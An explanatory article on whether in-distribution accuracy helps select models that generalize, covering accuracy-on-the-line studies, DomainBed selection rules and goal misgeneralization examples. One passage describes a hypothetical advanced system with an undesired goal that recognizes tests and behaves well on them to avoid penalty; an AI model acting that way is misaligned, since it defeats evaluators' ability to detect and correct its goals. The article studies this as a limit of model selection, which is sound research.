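# What in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy correlations imply for selecting models whose goals generalize

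## What does it mean to select a model whose goal generalizes?

Model selection is the step in machine learning where a developer picks one of several trained models, usually the one with the best test score. The candidates may differ in their settings, in how long they were trained, or only in the random numbers that started training. The usual score measures how well a model does on examples like those in its training data, but developers generally also want the model to keep doing the intended job when the examples change. A model can do well in training for reasons that stop holding afterwards. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as out-of-distribution generalization. AI safety researchers study one version of it, called goal misgeneralization, in which a capable system pursues the wrong objective in a new situation. It matters to both groups whether the ordinary test score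 helps a developer pick the right model.

### Training, testing and distribution shift

Training starts from a collection of examples. For an image classifier, each example is a picture $x$ paired with its correct label $y$, and the model is a function $f$ with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the $n$ examples small:

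$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimization. The "risk" is the expected loss over the distribution the examples came from, and it is "empirical" because the developer averages over a sample instead. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared it with eight methods designed to cope with new kinds of data, and found that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat them. But the formula doesn't take into account how the model reaches its answers, so two functions with the same average loss count as equally good.

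A model could lower its average loss by memorizing the examples, so developers split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other, held-out part. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution, meaning they contain the same kinds of situation in about the same proportions. Accuracy on the held-out part is in-distribution (ID) accuracy. Accuracy on data from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the change from one distribution to another is a distribution shift.

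Even an ordinary distribution shift can make a model much less accurate. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of new pictures from the same cameras and in 41.04% of pictures from other cameras in the same region, which showed the same species. The two sets of pictures differed mainly in background and lighting.

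The standard illustration of how this happens is a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). A developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network reaches a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. It then fails on an easy photograph of a cow on a sandy beach. Beery and colleagues had already reported a similar failure in a commercial image tagger. Its top label for a cow in an Alpine pasture was "cow", with 0.99 confidence, but its top five labels for cattle by the sea included water, beach and seashore, and no animal.

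The landscape here is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but stops predicting it, or predicts the wrong one, after a shift. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a more worrying example, a lung-scan classifier that picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing a collapsed lung. Such a classifier could miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

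Held-out testing does not catch this, because the random split copies the bias into the test set, where the cows also stand on grass. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people shuffle the data and that this shuffling does not happen naturally.

### Choosing one of twenty

Suppose the developer trains the cow and camel network twenty times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training photographs. The models score between 96.8% and 97.1% on a held-out validation set, and the developer ships the one with the highest score.

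This is close to normal practice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained models in batches of twenty, with randomly chosen settings. One of their selection rules was to keep the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They stated that this rule assumes the test examples will resemble the training examples. In their view, every selection rule requires such assumptions, because choosing a model is itself a learning problem.

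The score may barely distinguish between the twenty candidates. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that have equivalent ID accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. Even if one of those models has learned what the developer wanted, a procedure that responds only to ID accuracy returns an arbitrary one.

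Speech recognition provides a real example. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech model six times on the same 460 hours of read audiobooks, changing only the seed. The six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The seed with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice. All six runs started from identical weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training (dropout). With only six runs, the best held-out seed may have come last by chance. Even so, the held-out scores were so close that a developer who chose the best one would have had no reason to expect it to do better on Common Voice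 than a seed chosen at random.

### Goals, proxies and the cases that tell them apart

The six speech models differ in how well they transcribe unfamiliar voices, and we can describe that difference without the word "goal." The word becomes useful when a model behaves coherently and competently in a new situation but does the wrong thing.

"Goal" here means the objective that best describes a model's behaviour, with no claim about inner experience. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. They don't require the model to represent the goal internally or "desire" to reach it. By this definition, even the image classifier has a goal of sorts, either "name the animal" or "name the landscape".

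The intended goal is what the designers want the model to pursue. A proxy goal is a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) uses the example of a simulated mouse in a maze. The designers want the mouse to reach the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in almost every training maze. "Go to the corner" is then a proxy for "go to the cheese", and a mouse that follows the proxy earns nearly full reward. If the designers move the cheese and the mouse still runs efficiently to the empty corner, that is goal misgeneralization. In another well-known case, a game-playing agent ran to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin.

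A distinguishing case is a situation in which pursuing the proxy goal gives a worse result by the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this exact. Call one maze layout $\theta$, and call the mouse's rule for choosing its moves a policy, $\pi$. Write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the reward that the policy can expect to collect in that maze under the intended goal $R$, with later reward counting for less, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the same quantity under the proxy $\tilde R$. The maze is non-distinguishing if

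$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing, by a margin $C$, if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable result under the intended goal.

The definition is deliberately limited to cases where the reward counts against the proxy. If the only route to the corner runs over the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse collects the cheese just as fast as a cheese-seeking one, so that maze is not a distinguishing case even though the cheese is away from the corner. Among the photographs, a cow on a beach is a distinguishing case, unlike a cow in a meadow.

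A bad result in a new situation doesn't prove that a model has the wrong goal, since the model may have stopped working. Shah, Varma and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which moves through a simulated landscape with obstacles and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. In training it has a partner, an expert bot that always visits them correctly, so following the bot earns reward. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed a failure of goal. It steered skilfully around the obstacles and kept following the bot as it lost reward, even though its inputs included its past reward.

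The second failure was worse because the agent that followed the bad partner scored well below zero, while one that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an incompetent agent risks accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

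Shah, Varma and colleagues also require that a model be capable of the intended task in the new setting before they call its failure a failure of goal. They test this by asking whether a little further tuning would bring out the intended behaviour. Langosco and colleagues concede that failures of goal are harder to distinguish from failures of capability in classifiers. When a network misses a cow on a beach, "it aimed at the landscape" and "it cannot recognize a cow without grass" may describe the same fact. This difficulty affects the evidence because most measurements of ID and OOD accuracy come from classifiers, while the clearest demonstrations of wrong goals come from agents.

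Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One definition they criticize holds that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal predicts its behaviour. If a mouse seems to be looking for cheese, it is unclear whether it wants this cheese or any cheese, now or later. And in a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good for finding it, so aimless wandering fits the goal perfectly. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to evaluating goal-directedness, but they agree in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for attributing goals to such agents.

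These objections are fair, but model selection doesn't require a general theory of goals. Two stated hypotheses, such as "cheese" and "corner", are enough if we can build a situation in which they predict different moves, such as a maze with the cheese away from the corner. The objections are stronger when nobody has thought of the proxy the model learned, because then nobody knows which situation to build.

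### Two questions that sound like one

ID accuracy could help in choosing a model in two ways. It could rank the candidates by their OOD accuracy, and it could also separate those that learned the intended goal from those that learned a proxy.

There is good evidence that the answer to the first question is yes, at least across broad collections of models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on many image benchmarks. That doesn't settle the second question, because a model with the wrong goal can still do well on new data. Invented numbers for two cow and camel classifiers illustrate this. One classifier labels the animal but makes some mistakes, while the other labels the landscape and never misreads it.

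| | Held-out photographs | Photographs from a new country | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the animal | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Labels the landscape | 97% | 96% | 0% |

In the new country, the light and the breeds are different, but 96% of the animals still stand on their usual ground. The model with higher ID accuracy also has higher OOD accuracy there, so a developer who trusts the ID ranking deploys the model that labels the landscape. Only the last column, where every photograph is a distinguishing case, shows that this model is labeling the landscape.

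OOD accuracy depends on which other distribution a model is tested on, and there are endlessly many. Most shifts that researchers can conveniently collect preserve spurious correlations, such as the one between cows and grass. Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues call an OOD benchmark misspecified if its shift does not penalize reliance on spurious features. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy is largely a product of such benchmarks. If they are right, most of the evidence that in-distribution accuracy predicts OOD accuracy comes from benchmarks that don't test whether a model learned the intended features.

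A correlation can be very strong across models that range from poor to excellent and still be little help in ranking twenty candidates whose accuracies are within a third of a percentage point of each other. The held-out scores of the six speech models, for example, failed to rank them on new voices. Yet nothing suggests that any of the six had a different goal from the rest, so a failure to predict accuracy on new data doesn't settle whether the models' goals differ.

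The answers to the two questions differ most in a hypothetical case from *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022). The case involves two very advanced systems that are assumed to behave identically in training. One does what its designers intend. The other has an undesired goal but can work out that acting on it would bring a penalty. If a model of the second kind recognized a distinguishing case as a test, it could behave well there too, and its accuracy would then be high on every distribution the developer thought to try.

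## How closely does accuracy on new data follow accuracy on the training distribution?

Researchers had tuned image classifiers against the same few test sets for years, so high scores might no longer have indicated high accuracy on new images. To test this, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) compared classifiers on a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifiers did worse on the new photographs, but they kept nearly the same order, and each one's new accuracy was close to a linear function of its old accuracy. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports that accuracy in experiments of this kind fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand classes.

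### Thousands of models on a line

Miller and colleagues tested how widely this holds. They trained models on samples from one distribution, varying the architecture, random seed, optimization method and amount of data. Then they measured each model's accuracy on a test set from the training distribution and another from a different distribution, and plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers.

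Both axes use the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 95% becomes 1.645. Raw accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a trend that is straight in the middle of the scale may have to bend near the top, and the transform removes that ceiling. On 66 ImageNet models, Mania and Sra report that a straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.988 with raw accuracies and 0.998 after the transform, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. The largest error fell from 4.4 percentage points to about 1.

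The fitted line has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b.$$

For CIFAR-10.1, one of the re-collected test sets, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope $a$ of 0.842 and an intercept $b$ of −0.216, using models from the same collection. An ID accuracy of 95% is 1.645 on the probit scale. The line maps this to 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169, which corresponds to an expected OOD accuracy of 87.9%.

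Miller and colleagues found a close fit on most of the shifts they tried:

| Training distribution | New distribution | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-collected test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
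| iWildCam, wildlife cameras (models pretrained on ImageNet) | Cameras absent from training | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam (models trained from scratch) | Cameras absent from training | 63 | 0.536 |

The linear fit is best on test sets designed to replicate the original. It is looser on the wildlife photographs, which are closer to what a developer faces in practice, especially for models trained from scratch. Some shifts, including the Camelyon17 tissue slides from a new hospital, show no clear linear relationship.

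Most training choices move a model along the line, not off it. On CIFAR-10.2, the researchers varied model size, regularization and the optimization algorithm, tested networks after every pass through the data, and trained on random subsets from 1% to 80% of the training set. In each experiment the models stayed on the original line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Models trained on small subsets were worse on both test sets, by the amounts the line predicts.

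Pretraining a model on another, usually larger, dataset sometimes shifts the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned did better on both CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, but they stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a separate line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with unfamiliar camera positions, whereas satellite images are all taken from overhead. When they applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training on it, the models followed yet another line and lost less accuracy under the shift. So a developer can compare ID scores more safely among candidates that learned from the same data.

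If the twenty cow and camel networks followed the CIFAR-10.1 line, their ID accuracies of 96.8% to 97.1% would translate into expected OOD accuracies of 91.0% to 91.6%, a span of only 0.6 points. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts like this one, every model trained in the ordinary way on ID data alone lies within one percentage point of the curve. Even if the conjecture is exactly right, a deviation of up to one point is larger than that span, so the network with the best ID score could have the worst OOD accuracy of the twenty.

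### Why there should be a line at all

Older theory gave no reason to expect one. It bounds the difference between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions:

$$|\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

Here $D$ is the training distribution, $D'$ is the new one, and $d$ could be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $D$ and $D'$ give to any event. If $d$ is 0.2, a model with 95% ID accuracy can have any OOD accuracy from 75% to 100%, and a model with 90% can have any from 70% to 100%, so either could have the higher OOD accuracy. The bound makes OOD accuracy predictable only when $d$ is tiny, and then the two accuracies must be nearly equal. In the experiments, OOD accuracy was predictable even though it was well below ID accuracy. These results are consistent with the bound, but the bound doesn't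 explain why the points fall along a line within the range it allows.

The explanation that Miller and colleagues offer is a toy problem with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. Examples of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, centred at $y\mu$ and with spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ sorts examples by which side of a plane they fall on. Its accuracy is $\Phi\big(\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)\big)$, so the probit transform recovers the ratio inside the brackets, which measures how well the plane separates the centres relative to the spread. The distribution shift then multiplies the centre by $\alpha$, pushes it a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, and multiplies the spread by $\gamma$. Substituting the new centre and spread gives

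$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely a particular classifier aligns with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the models lie close to the line.

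The toy problem predicts that models' accuracies on the original and shifted data fall on a line when the shift rescales the data's covariance (the pattern of how pixels vary together), but not when it changes that pattern. When the researchers tested this by adding plain random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit was poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the images gave an $R^2$ of 0.93.

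The proof assumes that $\Delta$ is independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction, the second term can be large for some models and small for others, and the relation can be far from linear. An evaluator who builds distinguishing cases does something similar. For example, swapping cow and camel backgrounds shifts the photographs in the direction that a model labelling by landscape relies on. The Gaussian model therefore explains why an arbitrary shift tends to preserve the ranking, but it doesn't imply that a shift aimed at a proxy will.

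Mania and Sra prove, without assuming anything about the shape of the data, that accuracies must lie near a line if two conditions both hold.

One condition is that the two distributions are similar, as measured by which examples the models get right. For any three models, the examples that only one or two of them get right can be grouped by which models those are. Each group's share of all examples must not change much under the shift. From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, no group's share grew to more than 1.38 times its old value plus 0.8 percentage points, and there was a similar limit on shrinking.

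The other condition is dominance, which means that a weaker model is rarely right where a stronger one is wrong. Among the 66 ImageNet models, this happened on fewer than 9% of examples for every pair, and on fewer than 5% for about three quarters of pairs. It would happen more often if the models erred independently. For example, the rate would be 18% for two models with accuracies of 60% and 70%.

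Dominance alone doesn't guarantee that accuracy on new data closely follows ID accuracy. Mania and Sra construct three models that satisfy dominance perfectly and have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, but score 50%, 90% and 90% on a distant distribution.

Dominance can hold even when two models have different goals and reach their answers in different ways, as the invented cow and camel classifiers show. The landscape model has 97% ID accuracy and the animal model has 95%. The landscape model is wrong on the 3% of photographs in which the animal stands on unusual ground. If the animal model's mistakes are unrelated to the background, it gets 95% of those photographs right, so the animal model is right where the landscape model is wrong on about 2.9% of all photographs. This pair easily meets the condition by the standard of the ImageNet models.

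If the more accurate of two models has 97% in-distribution accuracy, it is wrong on 3% of examples, so the weaker model can be right where the stronger one is wrong on at most 3% of examples. Dominance, meaning that such cases are rare, therefore holds almost automatically among highly accurate candidates, whatever their goals. It was informative for ImageNet models, whose accuracies ranged from 21% to 83%.

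Whether the proof applies therefore depends on its condition on the distributions. In the example's new country, the share of photographs that only the animal model gets right rises from 2.9% to about 3.7%, which is within the limits that held for ImageNet-V2. When the developer swaps the backgrounds, the share rises to 93%, so the proof no longer applies, and the ranking reverses. But the developer would need labelled examples from the new distribution to know which of these situations applied.

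### Using the score to choose a model

A correlation across thousands of models is indirect evidence about a selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested selection rules directly in DomainBed, software for training models on several domains and testing them on one left out. A domain might be a set of sketches or the pictures from one wildlife camera. They trained 45,900 networks, with twenty random settings in each batch and three repeats of the whole study.

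They compared three rules. Training-domain validation is the selection by ID accuracy described earlier. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each training domain excluded in turn, scores the model on the excluded domain, and keeps the settings with the best average. It assumes the test domain comes from the same population of domains as the training domains. Test-domain selection keeps the model that does best on a sample from the test domain. The researchers call this an oracle and don't regard it as a valid way to benchmark methods, since it uses data the developer isn't supposed to have. It still shows roughly how much accuracy a better rule could gain.

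These are the OOD accuracies for ordinary training, with the average over the last five datasets worked out from the published figures:

| Selection rule | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Terra Incognita | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 52.0% | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 46.2% | 73.2% |
| Test-domain selection | 68.9% | 58.5% | 52.7% | 74.3% |

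On five of the datasets, the choice of selection rule makes little difference, and selecting by ID accuracy does nearly as well as the oracle, which selects using labeled data from the test domain. Most of leave-one-domain-out validation's shortfall comes from Colored MNIST. The oracle's advantage comes mainly from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife-camera pictures.

Colored MNIST is the dataset most relevant to proxies. Its images are handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label, but the relation between colour and label changes between domains. Arjovsky and colleagues designed a training method, invariant risk minimization, to ignore such unstable features. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the method's settings by ID accuracy, it reached 51.8% on Colored MNIST, close to chance for two classes. When they chose by test-domain accuracy, it reached 70.2%. The search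 therefore included settings that produced much better models, but selecting by ID accuracy did not find them.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, made a similar comparison on two larger collections. Models chosen by ID accuracy scored between 0.07 and 1.26 percentage points below the oracle. But they question how new the test domains in such benchmarks are, because most of the networks are pretrained on ImageNet and many test domains consist of ordinary photographs like ImageNet's. On Office-Home, a collection of household and office objects, retraining only the final layer of a pretrained network gave an average accuracy of 67.9%, while fine-tuning the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the OOD accuracy there evidently came from pretraining, and the small loss from choosing by ID accuracy is less impressive if the models had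 already seen pictures like those in the test set.

Researchers still rely on this rule, for example in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026). *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) points out that a developer who selects a model without using any deployment examples can still be using an unreliable criterion.

### Checking the line without labels

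Labelled examples from a new distribution are expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to tell without them whether ID accuracy will rank neural networks correctly on that distribution. They measured agreement, which is the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, and requires no labels to compute.

Across the eight main distribution shifts, whenever ID and OOD accuracy fell on a line, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, ID and OOD agreement between pairs of networks also fell on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. On the satellite images, for example, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Where accuracy showed only a weak trend, agreement did too.

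The developer can use this to check a new distribution without labels. They collect examples from it, run all the candidates on them, and plot OOD agreement against ID agreement for every pair of models. If the points fall on a line, choosing by ID accuracy is reasonable, and the developer can use the line's slope and intercept to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy. Estimates from a refined version of this method were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the satellite images and 2.1 on ImageNet-V2, but by about 5 on two shifts without a clear line. Checkpoints saved during one training run can replace separately trained models, but the results are less precise.

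The method assumes that the accuracy line and the agreement line coincide. Nobody has proved that they must, and Baek and colleagues don't claim that they always do. For classifiers other than neural networks, such as random forests, the two lines had different slopes.

The check could also fail if the candidates share a proxy. If every candidate labels the landscape, they will all give the same wrong answer on each photograph with a swapped background. The agreement points will then indicate high OOD accuracy when the true figure is near zero. The check is more useful when the candidates have learned different things, since a landscape model and an animal model would disagree on those photographs.

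### Tests on current models

The experiments so far mostly used models trained on one task with one labelled dataset. Many current systems are first pretrained on web-scale data, which makes the distinction between ID and OOD less clear because nobody can be sure what that data left out. In recent tests, "ID accuracy" often means accuracy on a labelled reference set.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured 326 ImageNet models. It scored OOD robustness as a model's accuracy on sketches, silhouettes, stylized pictures and other unusual renderings, divided by its ordinary accuracy. Across the whole collection, models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have higher robustness scores, meaning that they kept a larger share of their accuracy on the unusual renderings.

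Accuracy on the training distribution can mislead when comparing models trained in different ways. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, averaged 74% on ImageNet, compared with 81% for matching standard models. But the vision-language models had an OOD robustness of 1.00, losing almost no accuracy on the unusual pictures, while the standard models scored 0.56, losing nearly half. A developer choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the less robust standard models.

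The same study also found that slightly higher accuracy can come with much lower OOD robustness. A popular set of training recipes, A1, A2 and A3, combines long training with data augmentation and newer optimizers. Networks trained with A1 had an average accuracy of 80%, one point above the same architectures with standard training, but their OOD robustness was 0.31, compared with 0.52 for standard training. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the recipes encourage overfitting to the training distribution. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that training choices only move models along the line. Part of the reason for the difference may be that the unusual renderings are a much harsher shift than a re-collected test set.

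Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, tested model selection directly on vision-language models. They asked models whether a given object was in a picture, and chose among 21 candidates by error on 200 labelled reference questions. They then measured regret, the chosen model's error minus that of the best candidate. On 32 ordinary test sets, with questions about random objects, the average regret was 1.6 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a random choice.

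They then built test sets in which 80% of the questions were misleading. These asked about an absent object in a scene full of the things that usually accompany it, such as a remote control that isn't in the living room. Such questions show whether a model is answering from the scene instead of looking for the object. On photographs from COCO, nearly all the models handled the misleading questions, and the model with the lowest reference error was only 2.3 points worse than the best candidate. On photographs from two large collections, OpenImages and Objects365, it was 13.6 and 12.5 points worse than the best candidate, while a random choice was 11.1 and 8.7 points worse. In a follow-up on new images from those collections, models chosen by a score that also counted their measured reliance on the scene had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by reference error.

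It is also hard to predict which of two models with nearly equal ID accuracy will do better OOD. *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared eight models. In every pair whose accuracies were within one percentage point, the model whose reasoning steps were better grounded in the images lost 4 to 7% less under the shift. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), five runs that differed only in seed showed no strong correlation between ID and OOD accuracy on the group where the model did worst. Both samples are small, but the results are consistent with the calculation for the twenty networks.

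Language models show a related regularity, in loss instead of accuracy. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) found that the pretraining data determines how a model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. Model size, optimization settings and even large differences in architecture had little effect on this relationship. As in the older image results, different pretraining data could shift the line, but most other choices did not.

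### The case for choosing by ID accuracy

Defenders of the rule can accept all these exceptions because Miller and colleagues argue only that if OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy on the shifts a model will meet, the best model on the ordinary test will also be the best on those shifts. A developer can't test on future data, but the trend often holds across a whole family of shifts. Models trained on CIFAR-10 fell on a line for two re-collected test sets and for two other benchmarks with different picture sources. Seeing a line on one shift is therefore a reason to expect one on similar shifts. Apart from models artificially mixed with random guessing, the researchers knew of no models trained only on ID data that departed substantially from the line on such shifts.

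Most alternatives to relying on ID accuracy have not done better. When Miller and colleagues wrote, none of the robustness methods tried in earlier studies, including adversarial training and data augmentation, had beaten ordinary training on ImageNet-V2 or the satellite images. In DomainBed, the selection rule that left out a domain to imitate a shift did worse on average than selecting by ID accuracy, and the rule that did better needed labels from the test domain. Every developer already has ID accuracy, and on ordinary test sets, using it to select among current vision-language models worked far better than chance.

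A defender can also argue that relying on a proxy lowers ID accuracy whenever the training distribution contains cases where the proxy and the intended feature give different answers. If 3% of the animals stand on unusual ground, a model that labels only the landscape can't score above 97%, and a model that scores 99% must be getting at least two thirds of those animals right. There is some evidence that real models improve this way. Hesse and colleagues tested their 326 models on pictures whose backgrounds came from other classes, and the models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to depend less on the background.

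## When does higher training-distribution accuracy stop helping, or start to hurt?

The argument that using a proxy lowers a model's ID accuracy is based on comparing a model that uses only the proxy with one that uses only the intended feature, but real models can use both. When an animal is half hidden in a dark photograph, the landscape helps identify it, so a classifier that also uses the landscape will score higher on held-out photographs than one that ignores it. It will also make more mistakes when the landscape suggests the wrong animal. The last few points of ID accuracy then come from the spurious feature, and a developer who picks the model with the highest score picks one that relies on that feature.

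### Five patterns

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) describes five patterns that can appear in plots of models' OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. Four come from a large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and reported no case of more accurate models overfitting to spurious features. In the fifth, which Wenzel and colleagues did not observe, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises.

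| Pattern | Cause, according to Teney and colleagues | Consequence for choosing by ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild | The best-scoring candidate is also among the best on the new data |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: several features give the same high ID accuracy, but some are unreliable after the shift | The candidates' scores barely differ, so the choice is close to arbitrary |
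| Horizontal line, at low OOD accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing useful transfers | No candidate is fit to deploy |
| No clear trend | Underspecification on a harder task, where training also ends at varying levels of ID accuracy | A higher score is little reason to expect better OOD accuracy |
| Falling line | Training rewards features that mislead after the shift | The rule picks one of the worst candidates |

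A developer without data from the new distribution sees only in-distribution (ID) scores, which can't show whether out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises with ID accuracy, falls, or has no clear relation to it. Teney and colleagues suggest that the two rise together when the shift is small and follow the other patterns when it is larger. But they call this ordering informal and conclude that nobody can know in advance which pattern a task will follow.

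### Tumour detection at a new hospital

Their main example is Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue-slide images from five hospitals. The model predicts whether an image contains tumour, and the OOD test uses slides from a hospital absent from training. Miller and colleagues tested models on this shift, and those with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to about 95%.

Teney and colleagues started from ten networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different seeds. They froze everything except the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into an answer. Then they retrained that layer from scratch with ten new seeds, for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data) each. This gave 1,000 classifiers, which they plotted separately for each of the ten networks.

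The retraining seed made little difference, but the number of epochs mattered. For nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The effect is subtle. The ID accuracies span a narrow range, so the researchers had to enlarge some of the plots to see the trend.

To get a wider range, they trained 24 copies of the last layer at once and penalized the copies for resembling each other:

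$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \sum_{x}\sum_{i<j} \nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h)$$

Here $h$ is the set of features that the frozen network computes from image $x$, and $g_i$ is the $i$-th copy. The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how sensitive that copy's answer is to each feature. The dot product is large when two copies are sensitive to the same features, so the penalty pushes the copies to rely on different features. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to classifying the slides correctly.

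The diversified classifiers made the falling trend obvious. On some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so a developer who kept selecting for higher ID accuracy would have missed the best model for the new hospital.

Few developers would train classifiers this way, and the researchers did not diversify whole networks because that would have taken too much computation. Still, the ordinary classifiers show the same slope faintly. The trade-off also isn't inherent to the task, since methods that build in extra knowledge about the task have exceeded both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy seen in these experiments.

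### Did earlier studies look at too few kinds of model?

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed cases where OOD accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises because of the models they sampled. To show this, they took their 1,000 ordinary classifiers, kept only those trained for ten epochs, and put all ten networks on one plot. The downward slopes disappeared, and the points formed the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported for this dataset. The ten networks differ so much in OOD accuracy that these differences hide the trend within each network.

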